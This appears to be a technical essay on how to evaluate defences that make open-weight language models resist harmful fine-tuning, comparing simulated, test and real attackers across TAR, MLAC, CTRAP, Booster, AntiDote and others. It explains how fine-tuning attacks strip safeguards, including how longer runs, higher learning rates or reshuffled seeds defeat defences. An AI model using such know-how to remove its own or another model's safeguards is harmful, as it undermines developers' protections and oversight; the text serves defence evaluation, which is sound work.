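# Simulated attackers in fine-tuning defences: how well they predict attacks after a model's release

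## What the test must establish, and the three attackers involved

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Before release, developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge. But anyone who has the weights can continue training, and a short run on harmful examples is often enough to undo these protections. Researchers have developed defences meant to prevent this or make it take more effort. Some of these defences simulate an attack during training: the defender fine-tunes the model for a few steps as an attacker might, then adjusts the weights so that such an attack achieves less. Before trusting such a defence, an evaluator has to find out how well resistance to the simulated attack carries over to attacks by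 people who later obtain the weights.

A mistake here is hard to repair because a developer cannot take back an open release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two cases from OpenAI. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

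### The parts of a fine-tuning attack

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Training lowers a number called the loss, which for a language model usually measures how little probability the model gives to the next word of the example text. At each step, the training program uses a small batch of examples to calculate which change in the weights would lower the loss, and the optimiser (AdamW is a common one) turns that result into an update. The learning rate sets the size of the update, and a schedule varies that rate over the run, often raising it during a warmup and lowering it afterwards. The random seed fixes the program's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Full-parameter training can change every weight, whereas training a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and changes only a small set of added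 ones, which takes much less memory.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, give a typical set of values. They trained LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, with eight pairs per step, for three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. The learning rate rose for the first 337 steps, then fell along a cosine curve, and they did the run at three peak rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

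An attacker can choose any of these settings differently, and even a seemingly minor change can matter. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-ran the original evaluation of RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise. They kept the same model, code and settings, except that they turned on shuffling of the training data, which the original code had disabled. Trying a few different random seeds was then enough to make the defence fail.

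### The order of play

The defender commits to a defence once, before release. The attacker then inspects the published weights and picks a method and a budget of training steps, data, computing power and tuning effort. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the defender therefore can't win by out-training the attacker, because the attacker can always pick a longer attack than the one the defender prepared for.

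Qi and colleagues distinguish between whether an ordinary user will accidentally wear away the safeguard (the average case) and whether any adversary can remove it (the worst case). Claims of durability for open weights mostly concern the worst case, because a single successful adversary can circulate a copy without the safeguard.

Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only raise the cost of removing them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, a defence that trains against simulated fine-tuning, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of what it cost to train the model, because for that money the attacker could build a model with no safeguards. Their own example of a reasonable limit is 500 steps, which would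 cost far less than that. An attacker could easily go beyond 500 steps, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Work on these defences involves three attackers. The simulated attacker is used only during the defence's training, and the defender chooses its settings. The test attacker is an attack that an evaluator runs on the finished model. The real attacker is anyone who modifies the released weights to remove a safeguard, and neither the defender nor the evaluator controls what that person does. "Proxy" refers to both the simulated attacker and the test attacker, because they stand in for attacks after release, which nobody has yet seen.

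In practice the simulated and test attackers can overlap. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in its training. They chose many of these attacks early on, but added others after finding that they broke intermediate versions of the defence. This is sensible engineering, but it means that some of the test attacks influenced the design. Surviving such an attack is weaker evidence than surviving a held-out attack, one that differs from every attack the defender used to build or tune the defence.

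### What the benchmarks score

Evaluators judge an attack by two scores, one for harm and one for general ability. When the defence tries to remove knowledge, the harm score is usually accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Guessing scores 25%. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or is a component of hazardous knowledge, and left out the most sensitive material. (They count 4,157 questions and Tamirisa and colleagues count 3,668, so an evaluator should check which set a score comes from.) Li, Pan and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks what a malicious user needs, but say a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Low scores also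 need careful interpretation, since Qi and colleagues observed that WMDP accuracy is sometimes uncorrelated with whether the model has lost the knowledge.

General ability is usually measured with MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. They estimate that experts would score about 90%. Random guessing scores 25%, so raw percentages understate losses. A model that drops from 60% to 40% has lost more than half of its margin over guessing.

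When a defence relies on the model refusing, the evaluator has to score what the model writes. One dataset used for this is *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which contains 333,963 question-and-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Zloczower and colleagues used its harmful pairs as the attack's training data, then tested the attacked model on 1,000 held-out prompts from the same dataset. Qi and colleagues report a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 on BeaverTails, which they obtain by running a separate classifier on the model's answers.

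HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Its attack success rate is the share of test cases in which a classifier judges that the model produced the behaviour, yes or no. StrongREJECT grades more finely. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had noticed that many celebrated attacks got models to stop refusing and start talking nonsense. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts, and a language model grades each answer by the formula

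$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with nothing specific or convincing in it.

Measures of written answers have no chance level, so their scores can't be compared with guessing as WMDP scores can. The evaluator instead has to attack an undefended reference (the same model without the defence) with the same settings and compare the results.

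### Robustness within a budget

With these numbers in hand, the quantity that a test is trying to find has a short definition. Write θ for the released weights and a(θ) for the weights after an attack a. Let S be a safety score, higher for safer models (one minus the StrongREJECT score would do), C a capability score, and c the capability floor, the general ability an attacked model must keep for the attack to count. Robustness within budget B is then

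$$R(\theta, B) = \min_{a}\; S(a(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(a) \le B,\;\; C(a(\theta)) \ge c$$

This quantity is the lowest safety score that any attack within budget B can reach while leaving the attacker with a usable model. It can only fall or stay level as B grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still run any attack that fits within a smaller one.

The closest published version is in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). For each pairing of a model with an attack, including LoRA and full-parameter attacks, the paper tries 40 configurations. It reports the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a variant of MMLU, by no more than 10%. The budget is partly implicit, since an attacker also has to pay for the 40 tries.

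Defenders and red-teamers may report different results partly because they measure attacks in different units. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing units. They write that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* of harmful fine-tuning, while outside red-teamers find that the best defences last several hundred *steps*. Hossain and colleagues restate the larger figure as steps, which would mean a much larger amount of training. At 32 examples a step, one of the batch sizes that Qi and colleagues list for attacks on TAR, 300 steps already cover 9,600 examples.

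The floor c is needed because an attack can easily wreck the model. Hossain and colleagues found that without a limit on lost ability, their search produced models that scored as harmful on StrongREJECT but might be too damaged to give anyone practical help. They present the limit as a practical guard against misleading scores, and concede that an attack can succeed without respecting it. The choice of limit can determine whether an attack counts as successful. Zloczower and colleagues attacked the model Zephyr-7B-β after applying CTRAP, a defence meant to make the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while average capability across four benchmarks fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That is a relative loss of just under 13%, which exceeds a 10% limit but falls within a 20% one.

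A floor relative to the released model does not detect damage the defence did before anyone attacked. Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting a model with noise would make it extremely tamper-resistant. Any result therefore has to report the defended model's ability at release alongside R.

### What a finite test can prove

Nobody can compute R, because the minimum runs over every attack within the budget, including ones that nobody has invented. An evaluator runs some finite set T of affordable attacks and takes the lowest safety score among those that clear the floor. Since T is only part of what the attacker could do,

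$$\min_{a \in T} S(a(\theta)) \;\ge\; R(\theta, B)$$

and the measured figure is at best equal to the true one. It errs, when it errs, in the defence's favour.

Suppose ten test attacks leave safety scores between 0.70 and 0.95. The evaluator then knows that R is at most 0.70. If an eleventh attack lowers the score to 0.30, R is at most 0.30, and later failed attacks cannot raise that limit. A successful test attack therefore proves a weakness, provided the benchmark scored the answers correctly. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not work. Evaluators cannot generalise from many failures as pollsters do from many responses, because the test attacks are not a random sample of what real attackers will try.

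When an attack fails against a defended model but the same recipe readily breaks the undefended reference, the defence is the likely reason for the failure. The best result in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments is of this kind. On Zephyr, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every one of 21 checkpoints and at all three learning rates, though the defended model was considerably less capable than the original even before the attack (0.425 against 0.664). They decline to call the defence durable because the attack had a finite budget of three passes over 9,000 examples.

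Casper and colleagues observe that exhaustive testing takes too much computing power, and that safeguards that withstand some attacks fail against others. A claim that a defence works must therefore state its limits. Qi and colleagues give the example of safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The buyer knows that the rating doesn't cover longer attacks.

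### Three things a proxy might predict

A proxy attack that can't provide R may still predict something useful about stronger attacks. It might predict the level of harm after a real attack, which a risk assessment needs. It might predict how defences rank, so that the one that does better against the proxy also does better against the real attack, which would be enough for a researcher choosing between methods. Or it might predict only whether a defence meets some threshold, which a release decision depends on.

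A proxy can be good at predicting one of these and useless for another. Suppose two defences score 0.10 and 0.20 for harmfulness under a short test attack, and 0.50 and 0.60 under a longer one, and a defence must score below 0.30 to pass. The short attack ranks the defences correctly, but its scores are 0.40 too low, so both defences pass when they would fail under the longer attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same split when they compared automated graders with human ratings of jailbreak answers. OpenAI's moderation tool had a smaller average error than a GPT-4 prompt for rating harm (0.197 against 0.262), but its ranking of the jailbreak methods was slightly negatively correlated with the human ranking (a rank correlation of −0.10, against 0.16 for the GPT-4 prompt). The tool tended to score too low, which added little to its average error because many answers in the sample were harmless,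 but made its scores almost useless for judging which attack is worse.

Models can also end up with scores too close to rank. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models that Zloczower and colleagues attacked ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, against 0.528 for the undefended model. With a single seed per run, differences this small hardly establish an order to predict. Pass or fail is the crudest of the three measures, and a fail is the only result that carries over safely to larger budgets, because an attacker who can run more steps can always stop early.

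## Identifying the attacker a defence was trained against

Whether a test attack is held out depends on what the defender simulated, so an evaluator should establish that before choosing tests. Papers on defences usually give the details but scatter them across an equation, an algorithm and an appendix. The evaluator needs to know the data the simulated attacker trains on, the loss it lowers, its horizon (the number of steps it takes), its optimiser and learning rates, and whether it changes all the weights or only an adapter. It also helps to note what the defender measures on the model after the simulated attack, because the defence is trained to improve that measurement.

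It is easy to copy the wrong numbers from a paper. It may give one learning rate for the simulated attack, another for the defender's own updates and several more for the test attacks. The one in the main text is often the defender's.

### MLAC and task blocking

The idea of training a language model against simulated fine-tuning goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*. Their aim, which they call task blocking, is to make a pretrained model so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch, while keeping the model useful for other tasks. They therefore compare the defended model with a randomly initialised one, which has had no pretraining at all. For an attacker with n training examples, they define the advantage of starting from the released weights θ as

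$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

where M is performance on the harmful task, D_n is the attacker's data, θʳ is the random model and 𝓕 is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can search. The size of 𝓕 roughly corresponds to the attacker's budget. Blocking succeeds fully when the difference is zero or less, since the pretraining is then worth nothing to the attacker. During training the defender cannot search all of 𝓕, so Henderson and colleagues sample from a narrower set, which they describe as a proxy for the real one. An evaluator reading a defence paper is trying to find out what is in that narrower set.

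Their algorithm is meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. Meta-learning here means training a model for how it will behave after further training. In the inner loop, the program takes the current model, attaches an output layer for the harmful task and fine-tunes the result for K steps with Adam, an optimiser closely related to AdamW. It then measures the harmful-task loss after each of those steps on a separate batch of examples (call it ℓʰ_k after step k), and also the loss ℓᵈ on the desired task before any attack. The outer loop uses both to update the original weights:

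$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta}\Big(\ell^{d} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^{h}_{k}\Big)$$

where η is the defender's learning rate. Because of the minus sign before the sum, the update raises the attacker's loss, averaged over the whole simulated run, while lowering the loss on the desired task. The attacker also improves during training. The outer loop adjusts its learning rate and the starting values of its output layer so as to lower the same harmful loss. An evaluator therefore can't record a single learning rate for MLAC's simulated attacker.

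When the harmful task has only two possible answers, a model can reach a very high loss by reliably giving the wrong one, and an attacker could then get the right answers just by flipping the model's. Henderson and colleagues prevent this by fitting a small linear correction to the attacked model's outputs before they compute its loss.

The MLAC experiments used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The desired task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. Before training, all pronouns were replaced with "they" and "their", because with the original pronouns even a randomly initialised model passed 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples, so pretraining could add little. The defence was then trained for 50,000 outer steps.

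The test attacker was quite thorough for such a small experiment. It had 50 attempts to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze, and it could select the best attempt using the full evaluation set, which favours the attacker. Henderson and colleagues repeated the search six times with different seeds and subsets of data. Attacks on the MLAC model did about as well as attacks on the random model at every dataset size. Adversarial censoring, an older method that tries to remove the information from the model's activations without simulating any fine-tuning, made no apparent difference to the attacker's final performance.

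In the most relevant result, a horizon of K = 16 was already enough to hold attackers to near-random performance, although they could fine-tune the blocked model for up to 1,000 steps, more than 60 times the simulated length. So resistance can extend well past the horizon, at least for a two-way classification task on a tiny model, with the attacker's data drawn from the same dataset the defender had used. Henderson and colleagues leave larger models, related datasets and attackers who use adapters to future work.

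### TAR, step by step

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the same two-loop structure to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about eight billion weights. TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, they use Random Mapping, which pushes the model's activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) in hazardous text towards a random vector fixed for that token. At the same time, they run ordinary language training on other text to preserve the model's general ability.

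The second phase, tamper-resistance training, repeats one outer step many times:

1. Choose a simulated attack and run it from the current weights.
2. Compute the tamper-resistance loss on the attacked model, using hazardous text set aside from the attacker's training data.
3. Compute a retain loss on the model as it was before the attack, using text whose content the model should keep.
4. Combine the gradients of the two losses and use them to update the weights from before the attack.

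In symbols, the defender minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

where 𝓐_train is the set of simulated attackers, D_TR and D_retain are the two bodies of text, and the λ values set how much each loss counts. The retain loss has two parts, the usual next-word loss and a penalty for activations that drift away from those of a reference copy of the model. Note that the attack appears only in the first term. General ability is protected on the unattacked model, so nothing in the objective asks an attacked model to remain capable.

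Of the two phases, Random Mapping lowers accuracy before an attack, and tamper-resistance training keeps it low afterwards. With Random Mapping alone, accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions was 27.3%, close to guessing, but it averaged 61.6% after the test attacks. With tamper-resistance training alone, it was 47.3% before the attacks and 35.5% after. With both phases, it was 28.1% before and 35.2% after.

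Step 4 approximates the gradient. Calculating exactly how a change in the released weights θ would affect the attacked weights requires differentiating through every step the attacker took. With billions of weights, this takes a great deal of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attacker's total change as a fixed shift added to θ. They calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it directly to θ. The defender's update therefore ignores how changing θ would change the attacker's steps.

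**The tamper-resistance loss.** MLAC reverses the sign of the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a version of this, the model learned to make the loss enormous for the attacker's first few steps, after which it fell and stayed low. They had better results with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The attacker still lowers its next-word loss, but the defender trains the attacked model to have as much entropy as possible. By the end of training, entropy was high at every step of the simulated attack. An evaluator should therefore record the attacker's loss and the defender's loss separately.

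Running many separate attacks for every outer step would take too much computing power. Tamirisa and colleagues instead run one attack of K steps and treat the weights at points along the way as the results of attacks of increasing length. They give the example of scoring every fourth step, so a 64-step run would provide 16 attacks, the first four steps long, the second eight, and so on. These attacks all share the same data and learning rate, so they are far less varied than 16 separate attacks. Because of this shortcut, K is the number of sampled attacks in TAR's algorithm but the length of the simulated run elsewhere in the paper.

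The biosecurity model was trained against six simulated attackers, one for each combination of three data choices and two learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. The first data choice was biology text from the Pile, a large public text collection, and the second was biology text from a dataset called Camel AI. The third started with text from the retain set and switched to the Pile biology text partway through. All six attackers used AdamW without warmup, updated every weight and ran for 64 steps of 64 samples each, or 4,096 samples in total.

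For the third choice of data, the program drew the point at which the attacker switched from the retain set to the hazardous text at random from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 3, whose mean is two thirds. On average, the attacker spent about 43 of its 64 steps on the retain set and 21 on the hazardous text. The entry "64 steps of harmful fine-tuning" would therefore be wrong for a third of the simulated attackers.

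The defender made 750 outer updates with a different optimiser, ScheduleFree AdamW, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is also one of the attackers' learning rates, so the two settings are easy to confuse.

TAR is also the name of a method, and Tamirisa and colleagues trained several models with it, so an evaluator should name the exact model and version under test. For the refusal model, the simulated attackers fine-tuned on the rejected answers from a public dataset of human preferences, at three learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, and the defender made only 100 outer updates. The tamper-resistance loss was also different. It came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and it rewarded the attacked model for preferring a refusal. Versions differ too, because after the first release Tamirisa and colleagues found a lot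 of hazardous material in one of their retain datasets, cleaned the dataset and trained new models.

### Simulating a single step

Simulating 64 steps for each update is slow, and some defences simulate only one. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a penalty to ordinary safety training that limits how far the loss on harmful examples falls after a simulated harmful update. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the update is a single gradient step, scaled to a fixed length. If g is the gradient of the harmful loss 𝓛_h and α is the length of the step, then for small α

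$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\Big(\theta - \alpha \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\Big) \;\approx\; \alpha \lVert g \rVert$$

So the penalty roughly penalises the size of the harmful loss's gradient at the released weights. If that gradient is small, the attacker makes little progress on the first step, but the penalty does not directly control what happens many steps later.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, also simulate one step, but they want it to ruin the model. The defender minimises

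$$\ell(\theta;\, D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell(\theta;\, D_{\text{harmful}});\; D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

The first term is ordinary safety training. The second takes one step towards harmful behaviour and measures the resulting model's collapse loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to answering general conversation with repetitions of a fixed token, such as the word "error". This is meant to leave an attacker who keeps moving in the harmful direction with a model that can't do anything.

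(The paper is inconsistent about this. Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss *rises* during harmful fine-tuning and take this as a sign that the trap is working. By their own equation, a rising collapse loss means that the fixed token is becoming less likely. They may have plotted a different quantity, and anyone reproducing the defence should check.)

An evaluator could also easily pick up the wrong settings from CTRAP. The defender's own training uses AdamW, LoRA, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 20 passes through the data. The test attacker also uses AdamW, but with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The simulated attacker takes one plain gradient step with α = 0.1. This α isn't comparable with an AdamW learning rate, because the length of a plain gradient step depends directly on the size of the gradient. It isn't comparable with the α in Booster either, because Booster's step has a fixed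 length.

CTRAP's simulated and test attackers differ mainly in how long they train. The largest test attack used 500 harmful examples in batches of ten for 20 passes, or 1,000 steps. These examples were new, but Yi and colleagues drew them from the same distribution as the harmful data used in the defence. Their results therefore provide some evidence about longer training but rather little about unfamiliar data.

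Both defences come from work on fine-tuning services, in which a customer uploads a dataset and the company runs the training. A malicious customer chooses the data, but the company can control the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps. With open weights, the attacker controls all of these. An evaluator should note which situation a defence was designed for, because a fixed training recipe is a more reasonable assumption for a fine-tuning service than for open weights.

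### An attacker that generates patches

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal argue in *AntiDote* that simulating fine-tuning within every training update takes too much compute, and that approximations like the one in TAR can underestimate the attacker. They replace the fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, a second neural network that generates weights for another model. It takes the defended model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and produces a LoRA adapter, or patch, intended to make that model answer harmfully.

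The two networks train in turns. First the defender's weights stay fixed while the hypernetwork learns to produce patches that make the model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed while the defender learns to prefer the safe answer with the patch in place. The defender's safety loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\pi_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}(y_s \mid x) - \pi_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}(y_h \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

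where θ_adv is the patched model, π its log-probability for an answer, y_s and y_h the safe and harmful answers to prompt x, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Sanyal and colleagues compute the losses that protect general ability on the model without the patch.

The harmful prompts and answers come from BeaverTails and a smaller dataset called do-not-answer. The attacker's loss compares pairs of answers, whereas an ordinary fine-tuning attack raises the probability of harmful answers directly. The adversary's reported learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is the rate at which the hypernetwork learns, and the defended model is never fine-tuned at that rate during the simulation. The simulated attack has no horizon because the hypernetwork produces a finished patch in one pass.

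Sanyal and colleagues write that they assume an adversary "not limited by a specific attack algorithm or budget", but the attacker they train against is much narrower. It can only apply low-rank weight patches that their hypernetwork has learned to generate. In one respect it is more flexible than a fine-tuning attacker, because it can tailor a patch to each prompt, while fine-tuning has to find a single set of weights that works for all of them. It is hard to say in advance which attacker is stronger, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model that withstands the patches will also withstand hundreds of steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

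### Which defences simulate an attacker

Many other defences never run a simulated attack. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen methods into four templates by the loss the defender minimises. In their notation, 𝓛_align is the ordinary loss for keeping a model safe and useful, 𝓛_c is the capability part of that loss, and 𝓛_h is the loss on harmful examples. The table follows their grouping except for AntiDote, which they place inconsistently.

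| Template | Loss the defender minimises | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX (a training-free relative) |
| Information removal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA (first stage) |
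| Look-ahead | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$, with θ′ the model after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP, Antibody, AntiDote, KT-IPA (second stage) |
| Coupling trap | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$ | SEAM, SDD |

Robust-basin defences train the model to stay safe when its weights or activations shift by a limited amount, δ. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the activations at every layer during safety training. It uses the worst-case disturbance within a chosen limit, whether or not a step of harmful fine-tuning could produce it. LoX involves no further training and instead extends the weight change made by safety training along its main directions.

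Information removal changes what the model computes when it reads harmful text. RepNoise, for example, pushes the model's activations on such text towards noise. The defender needs harmful examples but doesn't simulate an attacker training on them.

The look-ahead template covers every defence that penalises some property R of the model after a simulated attack. The property can differ completely between defences. TAR's biosecurity model is supposed to stay uncertain about hazardous text, Antibody's is supposed to keep refusing after one harmful step, and CTRAP's is supposed to lose its general ability. A defence's name is not a reliable guide to this property. Henderson and colleagues call the models trained with their method, MLAC, self-destructing, but MLAC works by keeping the harmful loss high. Zloczower and colleagues therefore class it with defences that resist learning and reserve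 "self-destruction" for those, like CTRAP, that try to damage general ability.

Coupling traps tie harmful learning to a loss of ability without simulating the attack. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this training should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. SEAM trains the model so that its gradients on harmful and benign data point in opposite directions. This is mathematically close to simulating one step of an attack. If g_h and g_c are the two gradients, a small step of size α down the harmful loss changes the benign loss by about −α g_h · g_c, so the benign loss rises when the gradients oppose each other. But SEAM never evaluates the model after such a step, so its horizon entry should read "none".

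Both of Zloczower and colleagues' tables list AntiDote as a robust-basin defence, but their text discusses it as a look-ahead defence. The robust-basin label has some support because the simulated attack is a patch, a limited change to the weights as in the robust-basin formula, and the defender trains against a strong one. However, Sanyal and colleagues train a separate attacker on harmful examples and compute the safety loss on the model it has attacked. The definition of the look-ahead template also explicitly allows "a learned patch" as the simulated attack. Look-ahead is therefore the better label, as long as the evaluator also records that the attack contains no fine-tuning steps.

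On this reading, seven of the fifteen defences have a simulated attacker in their training objective. MLAC and TAR simulate runs of many steps. Booster, CTRAP and Antibody simulate one step, and AntiDote uses generated patches. KT-IPA trains against a sample of simulated attacks, and an evaluator would need to look up their length in the KT-IPA paper. VAA's developers run a trial harmful fine-tune to find out which safety examples the model forgets, then give those examples more weight during training. VAA is a borderline case because fine-tuning influences the defence, but the training loss never measures the model after an attack. An evaluator should still record the trial run's data and settings, because a test attack that repeats them isn't held out.

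For the other defences, most of the record will be blank. They have no simulated horizon for an attack to exceed, so the evaluator should record the limit each defence does have, such as the size of the disturbance or the harmful examples whose activations it changed.

### An example record

The following record describes the simulated attacker behind TAR's biosecurity model, using the settings that Tamirisa and colleagues report.

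| Entry | TAR, biosecurity model |
|---|---|
| Model before tamper-resistance training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Random Mapping safeguard |
| Type of simulation | Fine-tuning run from the current weights |
| Attacker's data | Pile biology text; Camel AI biology text; or retain-set text followed by Pile biology text |
| Attacker's loss | Next-word cross-entropy |
| Horizon | 64 steps, 64 samples per step |
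| Optimiser | AdamW, started afresh for each outer step |
| Learning rates | 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, no warmup |
| Weights changed | All of them; no adapters |
| Does the attacker learn between attacks? | No; six fixed combinations of data and learning rate |
| Where the defender scores the attack | At intermediate points along the run, for example every fourth step |
| Tamper-resistance loss | Negative entropy on hazardous text set aside from the attacker's data, weight 4.0 |
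| Retain loss | Next-word loss plus a penalty on changed activations, weight 1.0 |
| Gradient | Approximate; treats the attacker's change as a fixed shift |
| Defender's updates | 750 steps of ScheduleFree AdamW at 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

An evaluator can use this record to see what is new in each of TAR's 26 biosecurity test attacks. Twenty train on the same Pile biology text as the simulated attacker. The first differs from a simulated attack only in running for 500 steps. Only two use hazardous text from a source not used in tamper-resistance training. Two others use adapters, against which Tamirisa and colleagues found TAR's resistance uneven.

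The labels also need checking, because "R→F" stands for opposite training orders in the simulated and test attacks. In the list of simulated attackers, it means training on the retain set and then on hazardous text. In the test attacks, it means training on hazardous text for the first 40% of the steps and on retain-set text for the rest.

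## Why a short simulated attack can mislead

A defence can do well against its simulated attacker just by slowing that attacker down. A longer or differently tuned attack might still succeed, depending on what caused the slowdown, and a run of 64 steps may not reveal the cause. Experiments on language models support some of the explanations, but others rest on arithmetic or on results from neighbouring fields and are still conjecture for fine-tuning defences.

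### A toy attack

The following example is only an illustration. Shrink the model to a single weight, x. The released model is at x = 1 and the fully harmful model is at x = 0, so the distance still to go shows how much of the safeguard is left. The attacker lowers the loss

$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,x^2$$

where h is the curvature, which sets how steep the surface is at a given distance from its lowest point. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh at every step, so after k steps the distance left is |1 − ηh|ᵏ. The undefended model has h = 1. The defence cuts this to 0.01.

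| Attacker | Distance left, undefended (h = 1) | Distance left, defended (h = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, rate 0.1, 64 steps | 0.1% | 94% |
| Gradient descent, rate 0.1, 3,375 steps | practically 0% | 3.4% |
| Gradient descent, rate 1.0, 64 steps | 0% (arrives on the first step) | 53% |
| Fixed-size steps of 0.01, 64 steps | 36% | 36% |
| Fixed-size steps of 0.01, 100 steps | 0% | 0% |

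The 64 steps match TAR's horizon, and the 3,375 steps match the attack that Zloczower and colleagues ran.

The attacker removes 0.1% of the remaining distance at every step, at step 3,000 just as at step 1. It can therefore succeed by taking more steps, without the defence ever weakening. Over the first 64 steps the distance falls by 6%, which could easily be mistaken for a plateau on a noisy loss curve. Judged by the first row alone, the defence looks nearly perfect.

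Raising the learning rate to 1.0 takes the attacker almost halfway in 64 steps. A rate of 10 cancels the defence completely, because each step then multiplies x by 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, the same factor as on the undefended model at a rate of 0.1. On the undefended model, a rate of 10 would make x grow ninefold at every step, so an evaluator who tuned the learning rate there and kept it for the defended model would never try the rate that works. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that simply flattening the surface is unlikely to work, because it allows larger stable learning rates.

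They also measured how much the learning rate matters on real models. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to relearn hazardous biology and counted the steps until accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions passed 60%. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, their TAR model was still at 30.7% after 510 steps. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, it passed 60% after about 126. The undefended model also needed fewer steps at the higher rate (about 30, down from 93), so part of the difference is not specific to TAR. Still, a test at the lowest rate alone would have suggested that TAR prevents relearning.

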